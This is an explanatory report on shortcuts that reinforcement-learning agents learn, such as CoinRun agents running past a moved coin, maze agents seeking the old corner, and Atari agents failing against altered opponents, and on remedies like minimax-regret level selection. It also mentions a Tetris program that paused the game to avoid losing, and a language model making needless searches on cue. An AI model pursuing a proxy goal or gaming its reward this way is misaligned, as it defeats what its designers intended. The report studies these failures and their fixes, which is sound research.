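# Shortcuts that game-playing agents learn from reward, and how they are unlearned when the game changes

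## What these shortcuts are and what unlearning one involves

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives observations and sometimes a reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Games suit this method because their scores can serve as rewards. But an agent can reach a high score by relying on something that only happened to coincide with scoring in the games it practised on, such as the side of the screen where the prize always appeared. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. It may do no harm until the game changes. The agent then has to unlearn it, which can take a few moves or never happen.

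### A corridor with a coin

Take a corridor of squares with the agent in the middle and a coin at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin pays 10 points and ends the round. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next move, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the best policy as the one with the largest expected sum of rewards. Many agents also keep value estimates, which are running guesses at how much reward will follow from a position or an action. Learning then consists of correcting the guesses. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards what it has just received:

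new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward received − old estimate)

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It learns nothing about the actions it never takes, so designers usually add exploration, which means making the agent try other actions now and then, for instance by choosing at random on a small share of moves.

The corridor becomes a two-player game if two agents race for the coin. The agent can then play against a copy of itself, which is called self-play, so its opponent improves as it does. Self-play gives the agent endless practice, but only against opponents with habits like its own. If neither copy exploits a weakness, neither loses reward for having it.

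### Why training leaves a shortcut in place

In this corridor, "go right" and "go to the coin" both earn the full 10 points, and every practice round ends the same way under either rule. Once the estimate for going right reaches 10, the bracket in the formula is 10 − 10, so the correction is zero and further rounds of the same kind leave the estimate unchanged.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the positions. It had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit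 the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures favours shape, the rule a person would choose.

The rule a network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used position here. The order of learning may matter too. Geirhos and colleagues point to the blocking effect in animals: once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food just as well. Similarly, if "go right" already accounts for the corridor agent's whole 10 points, little error remains from which to learn about coins.

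For game-playing agents, a shortcut can be defined more exactly as a pattern that predicted reward in training but did not earn it. In the coin example, the direction predicted the points that the coin earned. This definition is narrower than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who also count a Tetris program that learned to pause the game to avoid losing. Pausing did satisfy that program's reward, so the fault was in the reward and could be seen without changing the game. The wider term "inherited regularity" covers any pattern that an agent carries from earlier play or training data into a changed or new game. Some inherited regularities mislead the agent, but many are useful.

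A shortcut can survive even if it involves visibly pointless actions, provided they don't lower the reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language model by reinforcement on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where running code helps. In one training run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. The researchers then put the tag on simple mathematics problems. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% on the same problems without it. Accuracy barely differed (83.0% against 84.4%) because the agent could ignore the search results, and the reward depended only on the final answer, so needless searches were not penalized. When training also subtracted half a point for every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, the search rate was 0.2% with or without the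 tag.

The habit sometimes reduced accuracy, however. When the cue was an instruction about answer format, accuracy on those problems was 81.6%, compared with 93.4% without that instruction. The habit also did not always form. Tags that suggested programming produced no comparable increase in needless code when attached to the mathematics questions, on which the agent had made little progress in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent picks up such a cue only for a tool it has already learned to use well. That may be right, but the cue's meaning also mattered. When they attached the programming tags to the factual questions, which the agent did learn, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points.

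### When the game changes

Now somebody moves the coin to the left-hand end. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the agent's training and those it now meets. Shifts vary in degree. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes Procgen, a suite of games whose levels a program generates from a number. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and test it on the full range. This test can reveal that an agent has memorised its 200 levels, but not that it has learned a shortcut that holds across the whole range. For example, a generator that always puts the coin on the right does so in the unseen levels too.

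A zero-shot test puts the agent into the changed game without further training. Kirk and colleagues also rule out any data from the test environment, so the score reflects only what the agent brought to the test. The corridor agent fails throughout such a test because its estimates don't change, so it keeps walking right. If it still avoids every obstacle as skillfully as before, researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

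Fine-tuning continues training the network on the changed or new game. Unlike a zero-shot test, it allows a fair comparison with a fresh agent trained on the new game from scratch. If the fresh agent does better, the outcome is called negative transfer. *Reset & Distill* (2024) demonstrates negative transfer on a series of simulated robot tasks and reports that remedies for loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn anything new, did not fully fix it. An agent that does badly after a change may therefore be holding on to a wrong lesson or may have become a poor learner in general, and a low score alone is not enough to tell which.

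### Two actions, with numbers

The formula above shows how long unlearning takes in the simplest case, where the two rules are treated as two options. After training, the agent values "go right" at 10 and still values "go to the coin" at 2 from early rounds. The learning rate is 0.1. The coin has moved but still gives a reward of 10.

Suppose first that going right no longer gives a reward. A greedy agent goes right, receives 0, and lowers its estimate by a tenth, from 10 to 9. After n tries the estimate is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 2.06 after 15 tries and 1.85 after 16. Since 1.85 is below 2, the agent then switches to the coin and finds that it gives a reward of 10.

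If going right still gives a reward of 3, perhaps because a smaller prize is at that end, the estimate after n tries is instead 3 + 7 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Tries of "go right" | Estimate if it now pays 0 | Estimate if it now pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 7.13 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 5.44 |
| 16 | 1.85 (agent switches) | 4.30 |
| 25 | – | 3.50 |
| 38 | – | 3.13 |

The right-hand column falls towards 3 and never drops below 2, so a purely greedy agent keeps going right forever, earning 3 points a round when 10 are available. By then its estimate of the value of going right is almost perfectly accurate, but the other estimate stays wrong at 2 because the agent never tries that option.

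Exploration lets the agent unlearn the shortcut, but slowly. If the agent chooses at random between the two options on 10% of its moves, half of those choices are the coin, so it tries the coin on one move in twenty. The first try raises the coin's estimate from 2 to 2.8, and the second raises it to 3.52. Two tries take 40 moves on average, and by then the estimate for going right has usually fallen to about 3.1, so the agent switches to the coin. The true average is a few moves higher because, if both tries come very early, the agent must also wait for the estimate for going right to drop below 3.52, which takes 25 tries of going right. With random choices on only 1% of moves, the wait is about 400 moves.

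A shortcut that still earns a little reward is thus harder to unlearn than one that fails outright. When a shortcut fails, each disappointing round lowers the agent's estimate of its value until another action has a higher estimate. If the shortcut still earns more than the agent expects from the alternative, its estimate stops falling before the agent switches. If going right had earned a reward of 1, the greedy agent would have switched after 21 tries.

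How the agent weighs past rewards also affects how quickly it unlearns a shortcut. If its estimate were a plain average of all its past rewards, then after 1,000 rounds at 10 points it would need more than 4,000 rounds at zero before the average fell below 2. With a fixed learning rate, old rewards count for less as new ones arrive. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, has a section on problems that change over time.

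None of these figures predicts how long a real agent will need, because a neural network has no separate entry for each option. It uses the same weights for thousands of positions, so a correction for one position also changes how it handles others, which may or may not help.

### Unlearning is not deleting data

The agent in the corridor has unlearned its shortcut once it goes to the coin wherever the coin is. More generally, in this report an agent unlearns a shortcut when its weights, or its working beliefs if it is a language model, change so that its behaviour no longer depends on the misleading pattern.

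Most of the literature on "machine unlearning" addresses a different problem from unlearning a shortcut. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) traces that work to the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Its original aim was to remove the effect of particular training examples from a finished model, ideally leaving the model as it would have been without them. Cooper and colleagues stress that such removal works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target a pattern that a model has learned across many examples. A shortcut is such a pattern. Every practice round in the corridor had the coin on the right, so deleting one round, or a hundred, leaves the pattern unchanged, and deleting all of them leaves no trained agent.

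The two senses of unlearning can require opposite changes in performance. In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) apply data deletion to reinforcement learning, where the agent must forget a whole environment, such as one with restricted places on a map. They define forgetting an environment as performing badly in it, and they fine-tune the agent to earn as little reward there as possible while keeping its performance elsewhere the same. An agent with a shortcut, by contrast, needs to do better in the changed game.

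Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, describe something closer to the sense used here. Their "association unlearning" disables a learned link and leaves the two linked things alone. They tested image classifiers, including one that learned to tell land birds from water birds using photographs in which most birds had a matching background. On the worst combination of bird and background, the ordinary classifier was right 11.8% of the time, and the best corrective method raised this to 81.3%. But the background was still about as easy to read from the networks' internal features (84.6% on average after the various corrections, 85.0% without them). When Lu and Ji amplified what was left of the link and passed the result to the network's own final layer, the old errors often came back in networks treated with unlearning methods, and much less in one trained afresh on balanced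 pictures.

That amplification is an experimenter's intervention that uses the correct label of each picture, so it does not show that the errors would return by themselves. It does show that a network can behave well while still containing the shortcut. Likewise, after the corridor agent switches to the coin, its table still holds a value for going right, and the agent would drift back to going right if the coin stopped giving reward.

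### Why not simply wipe the agent?

Most of what an agent already knows is worth keeping. An agent's prior is everything it brings to a game before its first move there: trained weights, assumptions built into its design, and, in a language model, remembered facts about games. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly.) An agent that values going right at 10 collects the coin at once in any new corridor that has the coin on the right, while a beginner with no estimates has to find it by chance. The filters of a convolutional network are also a prior, and Geirhos and colleagues note that for natural images this prior is strong enough that even an untrained network is useful for repairing damaged pictures. But no prior suits every game. Kirk and colleagues expect that whatever improves an agent's performance on one kind of change could harm it on another.

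The same four questions therefore apply to every case, from the small platform game CoinRun to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for testing AI systems.

1. What had the agent learned? A low score after a change does not settle this, since several different habits can produce the same failure.
2. What changed: the layout, the rules, the opponent, or the whole game? And did the old habit then fail outright or go on paying a little?
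3. What correction did people try? They might train the agent further, vary its practice, return some of its weights to random values, or, with a language model, change the notes and instructions it works from.
4. What did the correction achieve, both in the changed game and in the skills the agent had before? Where somebody also trained a fresh agent on the new game, that agent's score is the one to beat.

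## CoinRun and Maze: agents that learned where the reward used to be

The corridor with a coin is a simplified version of a real experiment. CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level and the only coin lies at the far right, with lava, monsters and other obstacles in between. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character collects it, touches an obstacle or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

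Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI designed CoinRun to detect agents that memorise levels. They trained agents on sets ranging from 100 generated levels to a practically endless supply, then tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on the new levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. But the coin was always at the far right, so the test could not distinguish an agent heading for the coin from one heading for the end of the level.

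### Moving the reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a test that could tell these two agents apart. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, in which the coin was worth 10 points and was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Then they tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents got past the obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers present this result, together with three variants in mazes, as the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

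An agent that ignores a coin in the middle of a level will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, which hints at a slight pull towards the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's score. If CoinRun agents learn anything about the coin from the standard levels, it has little effect on where they go.

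In the first maze variant, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse went to the upper right corner anyway.

In the second maze variant, the training target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not use position as a clue. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so whether this was an error depends on what the designers wanted.

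In the third variant, keys and chests, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but only opening chests gives reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a round trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "collect keys" may have been easier to learn because it is a less sparse goal than "open chests".

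### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent that gets stuck in a changed game and an agent that runs briskly to the wrong place can have the same score. The definition of goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues give is meant to separate them. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the changed game and, on average over the paths τ that it takes there,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

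The left-hand side is the probability of the path if whatever produced it was pursuing a goal, averaged over all the goals under consideration. The right-hand side is the probability of the same path if a "device" produced it, meaning something that reacts to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. A path that leads efficiently to a place where the reward used to be is likely under the first assumption and unlikely under the second.

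Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using computer-generated paths that imitated each kind of behaviour. The calculation gave paths to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to its real location. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in larger games, so for CoinRun they rely on showing that a plausible wrong goal explains the agent's behaviour.

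Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, to cover any learning system, but they require that the system be capable of the intended task in the changed setting. Provisionally, they take this to mean that a little tuning would get it to do the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. An agent that needed as much retraining as a beginner would not qualify. An agent that has misgeneralized its goal should therefore unlearn the mistake relatively quickly, but a zero-shot test cannot check this because it involves no retraining.

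Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally. "Pursuing a proxy goal" describes its behaviour.

### Two networks with two different shortcuts

The agent that failed in CoinRun could have learned to move right, or it could have learned to head for the tall wall that stood beside the coin in every training level. Langosco and colleagues tested the second explanation by making the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

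The agent's value network, however, had learned something closer to "move to the wall". These agents have a policy network (the actor) that chooses moves and a value network (the critic) that estimates future reward, both built on a shared base network. During training, the actor shifts towards moves that turn out better than the critic estimated. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate peaked with the agent just to the left of it, but the actor kept moving the agent forward.

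They conclude that the two networks have different inductive biases, meaning that they favor different rules among those that fit the training data equally well. The two networks' jobs suggest a more concrete explanation, though the experiments don't test it. The critic has to estimate how much reward is coming, and these agents discount a reward by 0.1% for each step they must wait. A coin 500 steps away is therefore worth 10 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.1 points, and a coin 50 steps away about 9.5. The expected reward also rises as the agent passes the obstacles, because it is less likely to die before reaching the coin. The wall is large and always next to the coin, so it is a convenient sign that the reward is near. The actor only has to pick the next move, and "right" is a good choice almost everywhere, including on the last step before the coin. Since each level ended at the coin, training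 never corrected either network for what it did beyond the wall.

The mismatch between actor and critic complicates any repair. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could keep a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every position.

### A few misplaced coins

Like the corridor agent, a CoinRun agent has no reason to unlearn going right as long as doing so always collects the coin. Atari agents keep shortcuts for the same reason, and language models playing ARC-AGI-3 can win a level and still hold a false theory of the game afterward. The obvious remedy is to include training levels where going right doesn't collect the coin.

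Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. With a share of 2%, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this failure further. Two per cent of 100,000 levels would be 2,000, and in each of them an agent that runs past the coin misses its 10 points.

In their replication, Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over a stretch at the right-hand end of every level. When the stretch covered the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere, including far to the left of any they had seen in training. The positions came in steps of 10%, so roughly two-thirds of the training levels must have had the coin short of the end. Langosco and colleagues' remedy, which also worked in CoinRun, used rare exceptions that could be anywhere instead of common ones close to the usual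 place.

Small displacements worked less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the upper right corner, and varied the size of the region. Larger regions helped, but to the researchers' surprise the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner usually ends up close to the cheese, so the wrong rule still works for much of the journey.

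All these agents trained with the exceptions from the start, so the results show how to keep an agent from learning a shortcut, but not how much work it takes to remove one after the agent has finished training on the standard levels.

### Correcting an agent that already has the habit

Bad results alone do not correct an agent whose weights are fixed. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. They then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

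Another of their agents, which never stopped learning, did lose its wrong goal. It earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always raised its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and by the end it chopped readily only when at least seven were standing. This recovery depended on a small chance that trees would grow back even when none were standing. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent's reward never recovered.

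*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that kept learning the game after the coin had moved, without receiving any reward in the new levels. It uses ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method of the company Aligned AI. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward in place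 of the real one.

Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins and compared it with three other agents. The baseline agent chose at random among running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The standard agent had only the original training. A "prudent" version of ACE pursued the average of the two hypotheses instead of having a human choose between them.

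| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, without human choice | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's small lead over the baseline may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin. The ACE agent's behaviour changed in the right way after only 100,000 steps of additional training, compared with 200 million in the original training, which fits the idea that a capable agent with a wrong goal needs little tuning.

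However, the paper's subtitle overstates the result by describing it as "solving" the problem. The claimed four-fold improvement compares the ACE agent's lead over the baseline, 16.20 percentage points, with the standard agent's, 3.63. The ACE agent got the coin 12.57 percentage points more often than the standard agent but still missed it in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent retrained with the real reward, which would show how much of the possible gain ACE achieved. They also don't report how well the ACE agent still played the original levels. They developed ACE themselves and have not published how it works.

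Continuing the original training can also weaken a shortcut, if the shortcut fails in enough of the training levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a maze in which the cheese nearly always lay on a dish. When the cheese and the dish were apart in 0.1% of the training levels, agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped as training continued. When the share was lower, additional training helped less and less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, those agents did much worse than others trained for 200 million steps on levels that were chosen more selectively.

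### Choosing levels by regret

The selective source is a program that searches for levels in which the agent falls short. To analyse why this should help, Abdel Sadek and colleagues first classify levels. In a non-distinguishing level, such as a CoinRun level with the coin at the far right, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing by C if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal, where scores run from 0 to 1.

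Write V(π, θ) for the score that policy π can expect in level θ. The expected regret of the policy is its shortfall from the best policy for that level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Over a mixture of levels, V and G are averages. Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high average score on a fixed mixture. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret, over every possible mixture of levels, is as small as possible.

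In practice, training stops at a nearly optimal policy. Let ε be the allowed shortfall from the optimum, α the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β their share in the levels the agent plays afterwards.

*Theorem 1.* If α ≤ ε, there is a policy whose average score in training is within ε of the best. After training, the same policy is perfect for the proxy goal but falls more than βC short of the best true score in the new setting.

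The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal, and does so in the most harmful way wherever the two goals conflict. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole score, in distinguishing ones. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which the tolerance allows. After training, distinguishing levels make up a share β of the total, and the policy loses more than C in each of them.

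*Theorem 2.* If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then its true score afterwards is within ε of the best possible, for any mixture of levels.

The proof relies on the smallest possible worst-case regret being zero. A policy that can observe which level it is in can play each level optimally, and so have no regret on any of them. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels.

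Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, C is 0.8, and the agent meets only distinguishing levels after training. The proxy policy in the first proof loses at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, so ordinary training may produce it. After training, it loses more than 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, forty times the tolerance. A policy that meets the minimax-regret standard with the same tolerance loses at most 0.02 on those levels, so the proxy policy cannot meet that standard.

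With the same numbers, a modest share of exceptions can be enough to rule out the proxy policy in ordinary training. The policy loses more than 0.8α on average, so once α reaches 2.5%, an agent trained to within the tolerance of 0.02 cannot be following it. A stricter tolerance lowers the required share, which is consistent with the gradual improvement that Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw in longer training.

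Theorem 1 only establishes that a bad policy can pass. Whether training finds that policy or a good one depends on the network's inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover. Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of this, and can weaken further if the agent cannot fully observe its level.

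An adversary that chooses the levels with the lowest scores tends to pick levels that cannot be solved, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner mazes, and the agents failed to become competent even in the standard levels. Maximising regret does not favour unsolvable mazes, because the agent's score of zero is also the best possible score, so the regret is zero.

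### What regret-based training achieved in small mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games modelled on the earlier maze experiments and played on 13-by-13 grids. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on the dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in its usual levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in its distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

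They compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels with two kinds of adversary. A replay adversary samples levels from the mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further practice. An editing adversary also makes altered copies of these levels, for instance by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments its edits could not move the cheese out of the corner or off the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests, so it could make more versions of distinguishing levels it had already found but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

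With ordinary training, agents in the corner game and the keys game kept the proxy goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough for agents to stop pursuing it. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The editing adversary did best when the researchers gave it exact regret values, which they computed by solving each maze. With those values, its agents remained robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Regret-based training took about twice as long on the same hardware because the adversary needs the agent to play additional levels to estimate the agent's regret.

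The 2% that worked in CoinRun is thus not a general rule. The dish game gives direct evidence that it also matters how readily the agent picks up the proxy. The agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers had deliberately marked the dish's position in six of them but the cheese's position in only one. When they reduced the six to one, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies made ordinarily trained agents considerably more likely to follow the dish, but had much less effect on agents with regret-based training.

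The method also failed in several situations:

- When the fixed mixture contained no distinguishing levels at all, an adversary that could only replay or multiply levels had nothing to find. An editing adversary that was free to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests solved this problem.
- When distinguishing levels were very rare, the weaker adversaries found too few of them.
- In the keys game, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training if it had to estimate regret from experience. It took the highest score the agent had ever reached in a level as the best possible score. Where chests are scarce, an agent seldom reaches a high score by luck, so the estimate of the best score was too low and the regret looked smaller than it was.
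- Some agents had blind spots. When the researchers placed the cheese at 122 different positions in a single maze, there were positions at which an otherwise successful agent failed.

The best results came from exact regret values, which can be computed only because these mazes are small. For three keys and ten chests, the program checks 21,600 possible orders of collection. Larger games would need good estimates of regret, and the failure in the keys game suggests that a more powerful adversary can make bad estimates more harmful.

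All of this also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that designers may well get the reward wrong in unusual cases. CoinRun satisfies it easily, because the agent can get 10 points for the coin wherever it lies. The maze with the red line and the yellow gem doesn't satisfy it, because somebody would have to decide which object should count before an adversary could calculate the regret of choosing the other.

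## Atari: agents that fail when the game is made easier

In Pong, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and the computer controls the left. The first side to reach 21 points wins. Researchers score a game as the agent's points minus the opponent's, so results run from −21 to 21, and well-trained agents typically finish at 18 to 20. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that such agents can base their moves on the wrong object.

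The cause is the way the opponent plays. Its program moves the left-hand paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is nearly always at about the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle instead of from the ball. The two clues almost always agree, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

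### What attention maps missed

An importance map, sometimes called an attention map, marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice. It shows where the useful information is, not how the network uses it. For Pong agents, such maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with either good play or a shortcut. An agent that watches the ball and checks the opponent's paddle to aim past it could produce much the same map as one that uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

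Delfosse and colleagues distinguished these two agents by changing the opponent. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In another, called LazyEnemy, it stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Neither change makes the ball harder to return, and a frozen opponent is easier to beat. But agents with high scores in the normal game failed even to catch the ball when the opponent was invisible. In a later test against the frozen opponent, the score of agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common way of training an actor and a critic) fell from 18 to −15, compared with about −21 for a player that moves at random.

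### Changing a game through its memory

LazyEnemy is part of HackAtari, a set of altered games that researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). The set now has more than 224 variations of over 33 games from the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents.

The source code of these games is not public, so the researchers change the rules by overwriting values in the console's working memory while an emulator runs the original program. For LazyEnemy, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is travelling towards the agent. Whenever the value is positive, HackAtari replaces the opponent's new vertical position with its previous one, so the paddle stays where it is.

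Most of the variations make a game easier or only change how it looks. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) had already shown that Atari agents do badly in unfamiliar modes of a game they know. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues object that such tests used more complex versions of the games. People also struggle when a game gets harder, so an agent's lower score there does not show that it learned the wrong thing. If people do better in the changed game and the agent's score drops sharply, extra difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

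### Six kinds of agent and 128 people

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that play from the screen image. DQN (deep Q-network), the first method to learn many Atari games from pixels, estimates the value of each action. C51, M-DQN and i-DQN are refinements of it. PPO and IMPALA train an actor and a critic. All six had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. They were then tested on 17 games with one to four variations each, without any training on the variations. The study's text gives 30 variations in total, but its list contains 32, the number used here.

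Scores in different games are not comparable, so the researchers normalised them:

normalised score = (A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's score, R that of a random player and H that of an expert human. In Pong, R is about −20.6 and H is 14.6. PPO's 18 therefore becomes 38.6 / 35.2, or 1.10, slightly above the expert. Its −15 against the frozen opponent becomes 0.16. When combining results, the researchers averaged only the middle half, so that a few freak rounds would not dominate.

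Every kind of agent scored clearly lower across the variations than in the original games. IMPALA's average remained above 1, the study's threshold for superhuman performance. However, the expert scores all come from the original games, so a normalised score above 1 in an easier game does not mean that the agent would beat an expert at that game.

To check that the changes were easy for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online for 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each participant was given one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes on the original and then 15 minutes on the variation. Participants received a bonus for high scores. The analysis covers 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, though the paper gives the number of participants as 134 in one place.

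For this comparison the researchers measured each player's change relative to that player's own starting level:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|.

A change of −100% means the player has become no better than random. PPO's change in Pong is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or −85%.

The human participants improved in 13 of the 15 games, and improved greatly in 11 of them. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. The table gives raw scores for eight of the games.

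| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's figure is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
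| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The figure of 10 games for IMPALA makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. On the published scores, one of the ten is Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a loss because the random player's score rose more, from 63 to 90.

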